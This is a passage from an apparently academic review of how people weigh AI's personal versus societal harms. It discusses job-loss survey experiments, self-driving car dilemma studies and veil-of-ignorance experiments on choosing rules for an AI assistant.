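According to the impersonal impact hypothesis, news changes people's forecasts for society more than their forecasts for themselves. Experimental evidence supports the effect on society. Neuroscience News reported on three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

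An experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* came closer to measuring personal concern. Participants read expert forecasts of machines replacing workers. Every forecast increased awareness of automation risks, but only one that named 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that people found the distant date more believable than claims of imminent disruption. If so, people may have doubted the nearer forecasts rather than believing them and assuming they applied only to others.

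Even the influence of news on general judgments may be smaller than the hypothesis implies. Technische Universität München described work by Pachur, who re-examined studies of how people estimate how common different causes of death are. Whether a cause was dramatic, and so likely to make the news, did not determine whether people overestimated it. Deaths among people they knew had more influence on their estimates.

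Information that involves the reader personally may have effects that ordinary news does not. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants used a generative AI tool to imagine themselves in a specific future episode, which made two long-term policy risks feel closer but affected their policy attitudes less reliably. The experiment suggests a possible limit to the impersonal impact hypothesis but does not refute it, because a danger can feel closer without seeming more likely.

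### How to test for social projection

Social projection, or judging the country by one's own life, can occur even when personal and societal ratings differ, because people can start from their own situation and then adjust. If everyone added one point to their own rating to get the country's, the gap would be one point, but every societal rating would still be based on a personal one.

As before, *p* is the harm a person expects for herself and *s* the harm she expects for society. Across a sample,

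*s* = *a* + *b* × *p* + *e*

Here *a* is a constant that everyone adds, *b* is how much *s* rises when *p* is one point higher, and *e* covers everything else that affects her answer. A large *a* can create a gap whatever the value of *b*. Projection makes *b* positive, which produces a correlation between the two answers.

The Swiss deepfake results allow a calculation of this correlation. The standard deviations were 1.70 for influence on oneself and 1.45 for influence on the population. The reported significance test implies that the differences between each person's two answers had a standard deviation of about 1.51. These figures fit together as

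1.51² = 1.70² + 1.45² − 2 × *r* × 1.70 × 1.45

which gives a correlation, *r*, of about 0.55. People who thought deepfakes influenced them a lot also tended to think they influenced the Swiss a lot, despite the large gap between the averages.

The link appears even closer in the Clearer Thinking survey by Travis M., where just over half of participants gave the same answer twice. If each answer varied by about 1.2 steps across the sample, which is plausible for this kind of question, the correlation was roughly 0.8. That is well above the 0.31 for the matched pair of questions in the 1992 election survey.

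A high correlation could have causes other than projection. People may hear that AI threatens the country and conclude that it threatens them too. A general unease about AI could also raise both answers. Travis M. asked about 16 dangers, from scams to the suffering of AI systems, and every pair of answers correlated positively, at 0.48 on average. A single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation. Answering both questions in one sitting probably raises the correlation further.

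To isolate projection, Fischhoff and colleagues used distance from the World Trade Center, which changes people's own risk but tells them nothing about everyone else's. People living within 100 miles put their own chance of being hurt in a terror attack at 30.6% on average, compared with 19.7% for people farther away. The risk respondents saw for the average American did not vary significantly with where they lived. People who felt more exposed apparently did not assume that other Americans were too.

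The survey could easily have missed a modest amount of projection. The correlation between distance and personal terror risk was only −0.10, so if half of it had carried over to judgments of the average American, the resulting −0.05 would have been too small to detect reliably with 973 people. The difference in personal risk estimates between people living nearby and those farther away may also partly reflect uncertainty, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Among those living nearby, 43.6% put their chance of being hurt at exactly 50%, compared with 19.9% of those farther away.

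Pachur's finding about deaths suggests that people may generalise from their friends and relatives more than from themselves. Someone who has watched three friends lose work to AI could raise her forecast of job losses for the whole country and still feel secure in her own job. Comparing her personal and societal ratings would not reveal that her friends' experience had influenced her forecast.

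## Survey experiments on jobs and support for AI policy

Researchers have separated personal from societal motives more carefully for job loss than for any other harm from AI. Most adults have some idea how secure their job is, and governments already have policies for people who lose their jobs. Researchers can therefore change what people believe about their own jobs, or about the economy, and see whether their views on those policies change.

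### Worry about one's own job and about everyone's

More people worry about jobs in general than about their own. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in early 2019, all of whom were working or looking for work. In both countries, more than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and about 10% expected them to lower it. About a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years.

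People's worry about their own employment was only weakly correlated with their expectations for the economy. Their type of job predicted the former but not the latter. This counts against social projection, which would have made people in threatened jobs more pessimistic about the country. In the US, people on the left were 0.2 standard deviations more concerned about rising national unemployment than people on the right with similar jobs and backgrounds.

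George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found a similar gap in Pew data from December 2022 (*Substance or Spectacle?*, 2026). Among employed respondents, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and 40% expected one on themselves. These figures do not measure fear alone, since a major impact could be a good one. The two answers were more closely linked among heavy users of AI. Heavy users who expected a major impact on workers generally were 51 percentage points more likely than other heavy users to expect one on themselves. Among light users, the difference was 39 points. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the time, so few respondents can have had much experience with AI that writes or programs.

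Surveys reported in 2026 found concern about AI-related job losses in both Britain and the US. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reported a King's College London survey in which 57% believed AI would lead to widespread unemployment. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) asked US workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, but 53% of those who did not use AI at work and 40% of those who did put their risk below 5%.

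Workers' fear of losing their own jobs may have grown. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 4% a year, compared with about 11% a year for the newer figure of 20% over two years. However, people may pay little attention to the number of years in the question.

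### The self-interest account

Political economists usually explain the link between technology and policy views by self-interest. In this account, a worker who sees that a technology can do part of her job concludes that she is more likely to lose that job or earn less. She then supports policies that would protect her, such as unemployment benefits, retraining or rules that slow the technology down.

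A simple formula shows how to test this:

*T* = *a* × *b* + *c*

Here *T* is the total change in her support for a policy, *a* is the change in the risk she sees to her own job, *b* is the extra support that each unit of perceived risk produces, and *c* is any change in support that does not come from fear for her own job. If self-interest is the whole explanation, *c* is zero, and an experience should not change her policy views unless it changes the risk she perceives.

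Self-interest can also reduce support for protection. Ranjit Lall argues that workers whose occupations are highly exposed to AI often expect it to raise their earnings, and finds that in Western Europe these workers support redistribution less and the mainstream right more. On this evidence, people's own stake predicts their policy views, and the views of exposed workers are those of people who expect to gain from AI.

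Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked British workers how they expected AI to affect them at work instead of inferring this from their occupation. 10% expected to gain and 24% expected to lose. The two groups differed on immigration and on investment in education and training, but their support for redistribution was similar. If people wanted redistribution mainly as insurance, those who expected to lose should have wanted more of it.

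Other surveys link policy views to expectations about workers in general. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) surveyed 1,035 people in Australia and found that those concerned about technology displacing workers were more supportive of a basic income, training and taxes on technology companies. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 people in the US and Canada and found that those who thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. But people who expect mass displacement may also be thinking of their own jobs.

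Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Occupation had no significant link with support for regulating AI, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. When asked to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, respondents chose those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally, so personal stake may influence what kind of regulation people want. But people who expect AI to change their own lives probably also expect it to change everyone's, and the comparison did not separate the two beliefs.

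### Using ChatGPT in a British experiment

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested the self-interest account by giving people direct experience of AI. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

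Participants then said how likely they thought they were to lose their job within five years, either to technology or to someone with better technological skills. On average, using ChatGPT did not make them think either was more likely. Using it made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat that government should restrict.

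These people clearly supported government training programmes more than the group without ChatGPT did, and they placed themselves further to the left. They were also more supportive of unemployment benefits and of a government duty to provide jobs, though the evidence for those two differences was borderline. The self-interest account does not predict these differences, since it implies that these people had no new reason to want protection.

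In the formula, *a* was about zero and *T* was positive, so participants' views must have changed for some reason other than fear for their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the reason was concern for others, since participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought that less tech-savvy workers might not.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers preregistered the self-interest predictions (recorded them before collecting the data) but not the sociotropic ones. They asked no multiple-choice question about how other workers would fare. On the closest questions, about AI's overall benefits and its threat to humanity, participants became more optimistic. People who have just discovered a useful tool may want training in how to use it, which is closer to a pocketbook motive. They may also think AI will make the country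 rich enough to afford more generous policies.

Results also differed between groups around the average. The table shows the share of each group who thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, and how using ChatGPT changed their policy views, measured on a five-point scale.

| Group | Fear without ChatGPT | Fear with ChatGPT | Change in policy support |
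|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 10% | Benefits and training each up about 0.3 points |
| Women | 13% | 7% | Benefits down about 0.3 points, training unchanged |
| No university degree | 6% | 14% | Up overall, most clearly for jobs |
| University degree | 11% | 8% | Clear rise only for training |

Some of this looks like self-interest. Women became less worried and less supportive of unemployment benefits, while people without degrees became more worried and more supportive of social policy.

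However, fear of job loss seems too rare to explain the whole change in support. Among men, average support for benefits rose by about 0.3 points, while the share who feared losing their job rose by 2 percentage points. If only those 2% had changed their minds, each would have had to move 15 points on a five-point scale. Smaller increases in worry could have contributed without being counted, because the share includes only people who called job loss likely. Support for government jobs rose by about the same amount among men and women, even though women had become less afraid. The groups were small, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

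The experiment also took place before most workplaces had adopted generative AI. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that workers may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely. In the American surveys by Hartley and colleagues, people who used AI ten hours a week more than others in similar occupations rated their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher on average. Using AI may not have caused the higher estimates, since heavy users may have jobs that are easier to automate. Still, if the British experiment were run again today, *a* might no longer be zero.

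### Warnings about one's own occupation

Golin and Rauh tried to change *a* directly. They asked workers to estimate their own risk, then told a randomly chosen majority the average estimate for their occupation from a 2020 survey of workers. They told some participants that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, who had analysed the survey, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. The stated source made little difference.

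Some workers learned that the figure for their occupation was 50 to 100 points higher than they had estimated. This bad news raised the average income tax rate they favoured by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) they wanted. They also became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

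This is the best evidence for a pocketbook motive in these experiments, although the figures describe an extreme case. Few workers can have been this surprised, because that would require a low starting estimate and a very high average for their occupation. Across broad occupational groups, the average fear in the new survey ranged only from under a quarter to nearly a half.

The effect on taxes is also smaller than a simple comparison of workers would suggest. Among participants who received no information, those with no fear of displacement favoured an average tax rate below 15%, while those certain of it favoured about 33%. If fear alone explained that difference of at least 18 points, a 75-point rise in perceived risk would raise the preferred rate by about 14 points, but in the experiment the rate rose by only 4. Either workers only partly believed the new figure, or people who fear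 automation favour higher taxes for other reasons as well.

The result is also not clear evidence of self-interest. A nurse who learns that nurses face a high risk learns about her colleagues' risk as well as her own, and she may support higher taxes for their sake.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, used a design that helps with this problem. They gave people information about how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work, and compared them with a placebo group. An accountant who reads about white-collar work is reading about her own kind of job, while a warehouse packer is reading only about other people's jobs. Any change in the packer's support for regulation therefore reflects something other than a direct threat to his work, and any additional change in the accountant's support reflects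 her personal stake.

On average, the information had only a modest effect. People who knew more about technology responded strongly and as the researchers had predicted. They became more supportive of regulation, especially when the information was about their own type of work. Both motives therefore seem to matter, at least among people who understand what the information implies. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, though, so knowledgeable people may have responded more strongly for some other reason.

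A personal threat may also change only some policy views. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

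One reason may be that money replaces only part of what a job provides. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, US, Denmark and India, with support from the AI company Google DeepMind. One fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if they could have 120% of their salary as a guaranteed income. These workers have a personal reason to want limits on AI but little reason to want more generous benefits, so a study that measured self-interest only through views on benefits would miss theirs.

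### Claims about the whole economy

Battiston and colleagues varied what people heard about the economy, not about their own occupation. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician, or to read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

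The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses in their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. As in the British experiment, people's policy views changed even though their fear for themselves did not. Battiston and colleagues conclude that concern about job losses in their study was sociotropic, meaning that it was about society as a whole rather than people's own situation.

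The pessimistic politician described the economy but also promised policies to protect workers, so some readers may have been persuaded by the promise or just repeated it. It is also puzzling that all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

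Other experiments with economic news found smaller effects on policy views. Golin and Rauh describe a 2022 study by Ladreit in which information about automation's effects on the whole economy changed people's view of the overall risk, but not of the risk to their own occupations, and did not alter their policy preferences. In the AI forecast experiment that UC Merced reported, 2,440 American adults barely changed their views on retraining or a basic income, whichever arrival date they read for AI that could replace human workers. A warning about everyone's jobs may need to include a political message to affect policy views.

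Arntz and colleagues tried to reassure a random group by telling them that digital technologies need not reduce employment overall, citing a study of robots across several countries. This reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from people who were pessimistic about technology, and their policy views did not change.

People who were more optimistic to begin with did become less supportive of government intervention. The information also had more effect on this group's worries about their own jobs and about inequality. Policy views therefore changed mainly among people whose worries about these two issues had shifted, and not among those who became less worried about national unemployment. This result could reflect financial self-interest, but it could also reflect concern about fairness to low-skilled workers.

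### When other people's job losses are one's own problem

People's policy views may change for partly selfish reasons even when their fear for their own jobs does not change. The dentist in the earlier example would lose patients in a period of mass unemployment, and could also face higher taxes and more crime. Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge that people who keep their jobs can have such reasons to support redistribution, and cite a finding that fear of crime makes rich people in very unequal regions more supportive of it.

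A question about losing one's job measures only a person's direct stake. The indirect stake is included in *c*, together with concern for others, so neither the British experiment nor the one with politicians' statements can rule out self-interest. Heinrich and Witko can isolate the extra effect of a threat to a person's own type of work, but the warehouse packer who reads about office workers may still worry about a recession.

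Researchers could ask people how they expect AI to affect their total household finances, including through prices, taxes and the wider economy. They could then check whether people's forecasts for the country still predict their policy views among those who expect the same effect on their own finances. This would detect the dentist's motive if she had thought through those effects, but the result would still be a correlation.

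A better design would describe job losses too small or too distant to affect the respondent. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this, with about 8,000 respondents in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. One group judged whether a single firm's decision to automate was fair, in four versions with different effects on jobs, wages and prices. People judged the decision less fair when it eliminated more jobs. One firm's layoffs are unlikely to cause a recession, so self-interest doesn't easily explain this result.

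The same experiment also gives some support to self-interest as an explanation, because price cuts affected people's judgments more than job losses did. But people may have been thinking of consumers in general rather than their own purchases. Comparing the firms' products, which were cars, smartphones, vaccines or planes, could help distinguish the two. Hardly anyone buys a plane, so if a price cut made automation seem as fair for planes as for smartphones, people were probably not thinking of their own purchases.

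However, people can judge a firm unfair without giving anything up, and that judgment is not the same as supporting a policy. Magistro and colleagues found that people who read about both the drawbacks and the benefits of automation thought it fairer than people who read only about the drawbacks, but the two groups supported the same policies. To learn how much people will give up for others, researchers would need to ask about a policy with a stated cost. They could propose a retraining tax like the one suggested earlier for the call-centre worker, set it at a fixed amount, and randomly vary whether it helps workers in the respondent's own industry, another industry or another country. Support for retraining foreign workers would be hard to attribute to fear for one's own job or national economy.

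## Choice experiments in which people judge for themselves and for everyone

Experiments about jobs cannot easily separate people's concern for their own finances from their concern for society, because a warning about someone's occupation also applies to her colleagues. Two other lines of research control more directly what a person stands to gain or lose. In one, people judge what a self-driving car should do in a crash and then say whether they would buy that car. In the other, they choose a rule for an AI assistant, either knowing or not knowing whether it will help them.

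### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Suppose a self-driving car cannot stop in time to avoid ten pedestrians. It can hit them, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. A *sacrificing car* takes whichever course saves the most lives, and a *protective car* always saves its passenger. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan put versions of this problem to US residents in six online surveys. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned 25 cents each. The ratings and points in the table go up to 100.

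| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing the passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car that might have to sacrifice them and a companion, such as a relative | Median likelihood of buying: 19 for the sacrificing car, 50 for the protective one |
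| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among ways to program a car | Sacrificing the passenger to save ten: median 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Median morality 70, but average support for the law below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such regulation | Median likelihood of buying: 59 without it, 21 with it |

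Study 4 is the cleanest comparison because only the car's owner changes while the crash stays the same. Even so, 33 points is not a firm rejection. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the paper, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) describe three options: sacrifice, protect, or pick at random. If participants in Study 4 had those three, 33 points is an even share. The drop in Study 3 looks much steeper, perhaps because participants were imagining a relative sitting beside them.

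People also distinguished between what is right and what the law should require. In Study 5, support for a legal requirement was highest when a car's algorithm could save ten people, but the 95% confidence interval for the average was only 33 to 46. Participants were even less willing to require the same sacrifice of human drivers.

### Why a rule that people approve of can fail

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*, where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do so. For example, an invented town has a million residents, who each own a self-driving car and also walk. Once a year, one of the cars has to kill either its only passenger or ten pedestrians. The table gives a resident's yearly chance of dying this way, in millionths.

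| | All other cars sacrifice | All other cars protect |
|---|---|---|
| Her car sacrifices | 1 | 11 |
| Her car protects | 0 | 10 |

A protective car lowers its buyer's risk by 1 in a million, whatever her neighbours buy. If everyone buys one for that reason, everyone's risk is 10 in a million, when it could have been 1 in a million.

A law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers would lower a resident's risk from 10 to 1, so even a wholly selfish resident should vote for it. Most participants did not favour such a law, so a correct calculation of self-interest cannot explain their answers. They may have disliked the idea of the state ordering a death, or they may have pictured themselves only as passengers.

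The law could also backfire. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, and they worry that people will put off buying cars that might sacrifice them. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in the town, and protective self-driving cars would kill 10. Each year of delay then means 90 more deaths. The law saves 9 lives a year once everyone has switched, so a one-year delay would cancel ten years of its benefit. This argument depends on what people in 2015 said they would buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that opinion on such a new issue may not last.

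### Drivers who are also pedestrians

Martin and colleagues objected that the surveys asked people to imagine being in the car but not in front of it, although everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik tested this objection in *Autonomous Vehicles*. In their first experiment, 300 people divided a budget of £50,000 between a car that would sacrifice its passenger and one that would protect its passenger. Some read that they were the sole passenger, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Those who considered both roles were willing to spend more on the sacrificing car, in line with their moral judgments.

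This probably doesn't remove the dilemma. A buyer's own car is very unlikely to be the one that hits her, so in the invented town a sacrificing car still adds one in a million to her risk, however much she walks. The new scenario encourages people to choose as if a single purchase set the rule for every car. They may well accept a risk to themselves under a rule that also protects them, but they might not accept it if no one else did.

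Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned people in Germany to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In two experiments with 690 people in total, those answering as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those answering as passengers were the least willing. Most passengers still thought the car should sacrifice them to save a group of pedestrians. With the numbers reversed, most pedestrians were willing to die to save a carload of passengers.

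The imagined role had a modest effect in the United States too. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to choose between saving one passenger and saving one pedestrian. In their first study, 32.4% of those imagining themselves as the passenger chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those imagining themselves as the pedestrian. Time pressure made a larger difference. The share choosing to sacrifice the pedestrian was 21.5% among people with about five seconds to answer and 36.5% among those with up to 30. The effect of the role was not statistically significant in two of the six online studies, but its estimated size was similar to that in the others, so those two probably had too few participants to detect it.

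Imagining themselves in a self-driving car shifts people's view of what it should do, but usually not enough to reverse that view when many lives are at stake. Their preference reverses when they are asked which car they would buy.

### Doubts about hypothetical choices

People might claim to be willing to die for others because it sounds noble. Mayer and colleagues checked this with 1,380 people, all of whom imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should kill the passengers to save the pedestrian. The rest saw a statement that it should, paired with one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the statements, or instead with both or neither. The researchers could use these answers to estimate the group's opinion, but not to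 work out any individual's.

About 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months. If *q* is the share of people who want the car to save them, the share answering "both or neither" should be

0.158 × *q* + 0.842 × (1 − *q*)

If 57% gave that answer, for instance, *q* would be about 40%. The actual estimate was 40.1%, almost the same as the 41.0% who said so openly. Samples of this size could hide a difference of up to about 6 points, but the comparison rules out the idea that most of the self-sacrifice was only meant to look good.

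These experiments do not establish that people would act on their answers, because people can give a sincere opinion about an imaginary crash without facing any consequences. Mayer and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study by Kallioinen and colleagues that came somewhat closer to a real threat. People who experienced the scene as passengers were less willing to send the car off a cliff than those who saw it as pedestrians. The purchase questions have the same weakness, since nobody in the 2015 surveys had to pay for a car.

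There is little evidence from other cultures. Mayer and colleagues point out that most studies comparing passengers with pedestrians have used well-educated Western samples. The Moral Machine, however, was an online experiment with millions of participants from more than 200 countries. Sparing more lives was among their strongest preferences, although preferences varied considerably.

### Choosing a rule behind a veil of ignorance

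The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if behind a *veil of ignorance*, not knowing their own place in society, so that nobody could tailor the rules to suit themselves. Rawls predicted that people would favour the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise total welfare.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an AI assistant. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse, and expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The other three members were bots, though the researchers presented them as people in most of the studies.

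Each participant chose a rule for the assistant, either to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Only half the participants knew which field they had when they chose.

The *odds* of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't. The last column of the table gives the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, divided by the same odds for people who knew their field.

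| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Written description, larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

A majority behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, an article on DeepMind's website, Gabriel and McKee (2023) describe a chart in which the share was almost 75% behind the veil and almost 25% among people who knew their field. The second figure is suspect because the same description calls the second bar about half the height of the first. The share should also have been above 25% even if everyone had chosen selfishly, since about half of the people who knew their field had sparse ones and stood to gain from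 the rule. The larger second study points to a smaller effect. If 75% chose to help the worst-off behind the veil there too, an odds ratio of 2.6 would put the other group at about 54%. This conversion is rough because the published ratio adjusts for which field people had.

The article also claims that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the paper reports no significant effect in the fifth. Participants in that version saw bar charts of who would get what, without a sentence describing either rule. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may explain part of the effect that the researchers attribute to the veil.

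### Fairness, insurance and second thoughts

People behind the veil, who don't know which field is theirs, might help the worst-off out of fairness or because they could turn out to be among them. To find out which, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice and counted the answers that mentioned fairness or equality. Such answers were more common behind the veil in four of the five studies. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views.

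This favours fairness, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, and those who had just helped the worst-off had an obvious reason to mention fairness. In the fifth study, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often but did not choose differently. In the fourth, people behind the veil helped the worst-off more often even though they knew the others were bots, which cannot benefit from fairness. A wish to insure themselves against getting a bad field explains that result more easily than fairness does.

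The researchers also tested whether people would keep their rule. After the harvest, each participant learned of a new, randomly chosen field and said which rule they would want for another, hypothetical round. Some people's rule had helped them the first time but would not help them now. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29% kept their rule if they had chosen behind the veil and 33% if they had known their field.

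Part of the difference between 66% and 30% probably comes from who was in each group. Some people who knew they had a sparse field must have chosen to help the worst-off for their own benefit, so they had good reason to switch when they moved to a dense one. The veil prevented that kind of choice. Even so, about a third of the people who chose the rule behind the veil gave it up once it stopped helping them.

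The studies used British residents and one harvesting task. Interviewed for *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"* (Dolan, 2023), the researchers said they would like to see tests with other AI applications and in other cultures. Earlier veil-of-ignorance experiments, which were not about AI, took place in India, Sweden and the US.

### The veil applied to cars and ventilators

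Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, had already applied the veil of ignorance to self-driving cars. People who first reasoned behind the veil later favoured a policy that saved more lives. *Moral Decision Making*, a review that defends the work of Martin and colleagues, objects that in the veil exercise, saving the most lives was also the safest choice for oneself. Participants were told to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective" and given a 9 in 10 chance of living if the car swerved, against 1 in 10 if it did not. The objection applies less to the policy question, which people answered after the exercise. Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, found that the veil's effect on judgments about such dilemmas seems to depend on the order in which people learn the facts.

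A medical experiment shows more clearly how a personal stake can drive views on a public rule. In Huang, Bernhard and colleagues' *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, people considered whether scarce ventilators should go to younger COVID-19 patients first. Older participants opposed this, but supported it when asked what they would want if they did not know their age. The result held in a second study with 1,276 people.

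### Endorsing a rule and accepting it for oneself

A transport department could ask residents what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, whether the law should require it, and whether they would buy a car that does it. Going by the 2015 surveys, a typical resident would want the car to save the most lives, but would oppose the law and prefer to buy a different car. Officials who asked only the first question would believe they had public support for a rule that many of the same people would resist.

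The resident of the invented town can sincerely think that everyone should have a sacrificing car and, without contradicting herself, refuse to be the only one who does. The department needs her first answer, a judgment about society, to decide which rule people consider right. It needs her last answer, which is partly a judgment about her own safety, to predict how many people will use the cars. It could also ask whether she would accept a sacrificing car if everyone else had to have one. Participants in Study 6 answered a similar question, and their low median of 21 suggests that a shared obligation would not persuade many people, at least while they picture themselves only as passengers.

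The same difficulty arises when AI decides whom to help first. A resident may tell a consultation that a public service should use AI to find the neediest applicants, but object when her own application drops down the list. Organisers who ask only which rules an AI system should follow would record her support and miss her objection. They could first ask what she considers fair behind a veil of ignorance, without telling her where she would stand under the rule, then tell her and ask again.

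## Randomised tests of question wording and framing

The wording of a question can affect whose harm people consider when they answer it. Researchers measure this with split-ballot experiments, which give random groups different wordings of a question, or by having random groups read different texts before answering the same question. Each wording or text is a *frame*, a way of presenting a subject that emphasises some parts of it over others. For example, one article might frame AI as a threat to jobs and another as a threat to human survival.

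### "We" and "I"

Even a pronoun may work as a frame. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*) links using "we" rather than "I" to seeing more threat in AI. The proposed explanation is *scope expansion*, which means considering a wider range of people and effects. A link alone could also arise because people who already think of AI as a shared danger are more inclined to say "we". Researchers can rule that out by assigning the pronoun at random.

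Scope expansion could make AI seem more threatening without changing anyone's view of how dangerous it is. Suppose a woman thinks that each person she knows has a 2% chance of losing money to an AI scam this year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one person in her family of four loses money is then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. For her workplace of 50 people, it is about 64%. If a pollster asks her how likely AI scams are to harm "us", she may answer 2%, 8% or 64%, depending on whether she is thinking of a typical person, anyone in her family or anyone at her workplace.

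In the earlier formula for overall concern, thinking about more people would lower *w*, the weight a person gives to her own fate. A question about "us" would therefore make the dentist sound more worried, because she expected much more harm to society than to herself. It would make the translator sound less worried, because she rated the harm to herself at 8 and to society at 3. If her *w* fell from 0.8 to 0.5, her concern would drop from 7 to 5.5. But hardly anyone in the Clearer Thinking survey resembled the translator, so asking about "us" should raise average concern.

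If "we" changes only whom respondents are thinking about, it should raise perceived risk only slightly. Judging by the average ratings in the Wisconsin poll, perceived risk would rise by just 0.70 points on a five-point scale even if everyone switched from thinking only of themselves to thinking only of society, and changing a pronoun is unlikely to cause so complete a switch. A larger effect would suggest that "we" had also changed what people believed or how willing they were to agree.

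### Three ways a frame can change an answer

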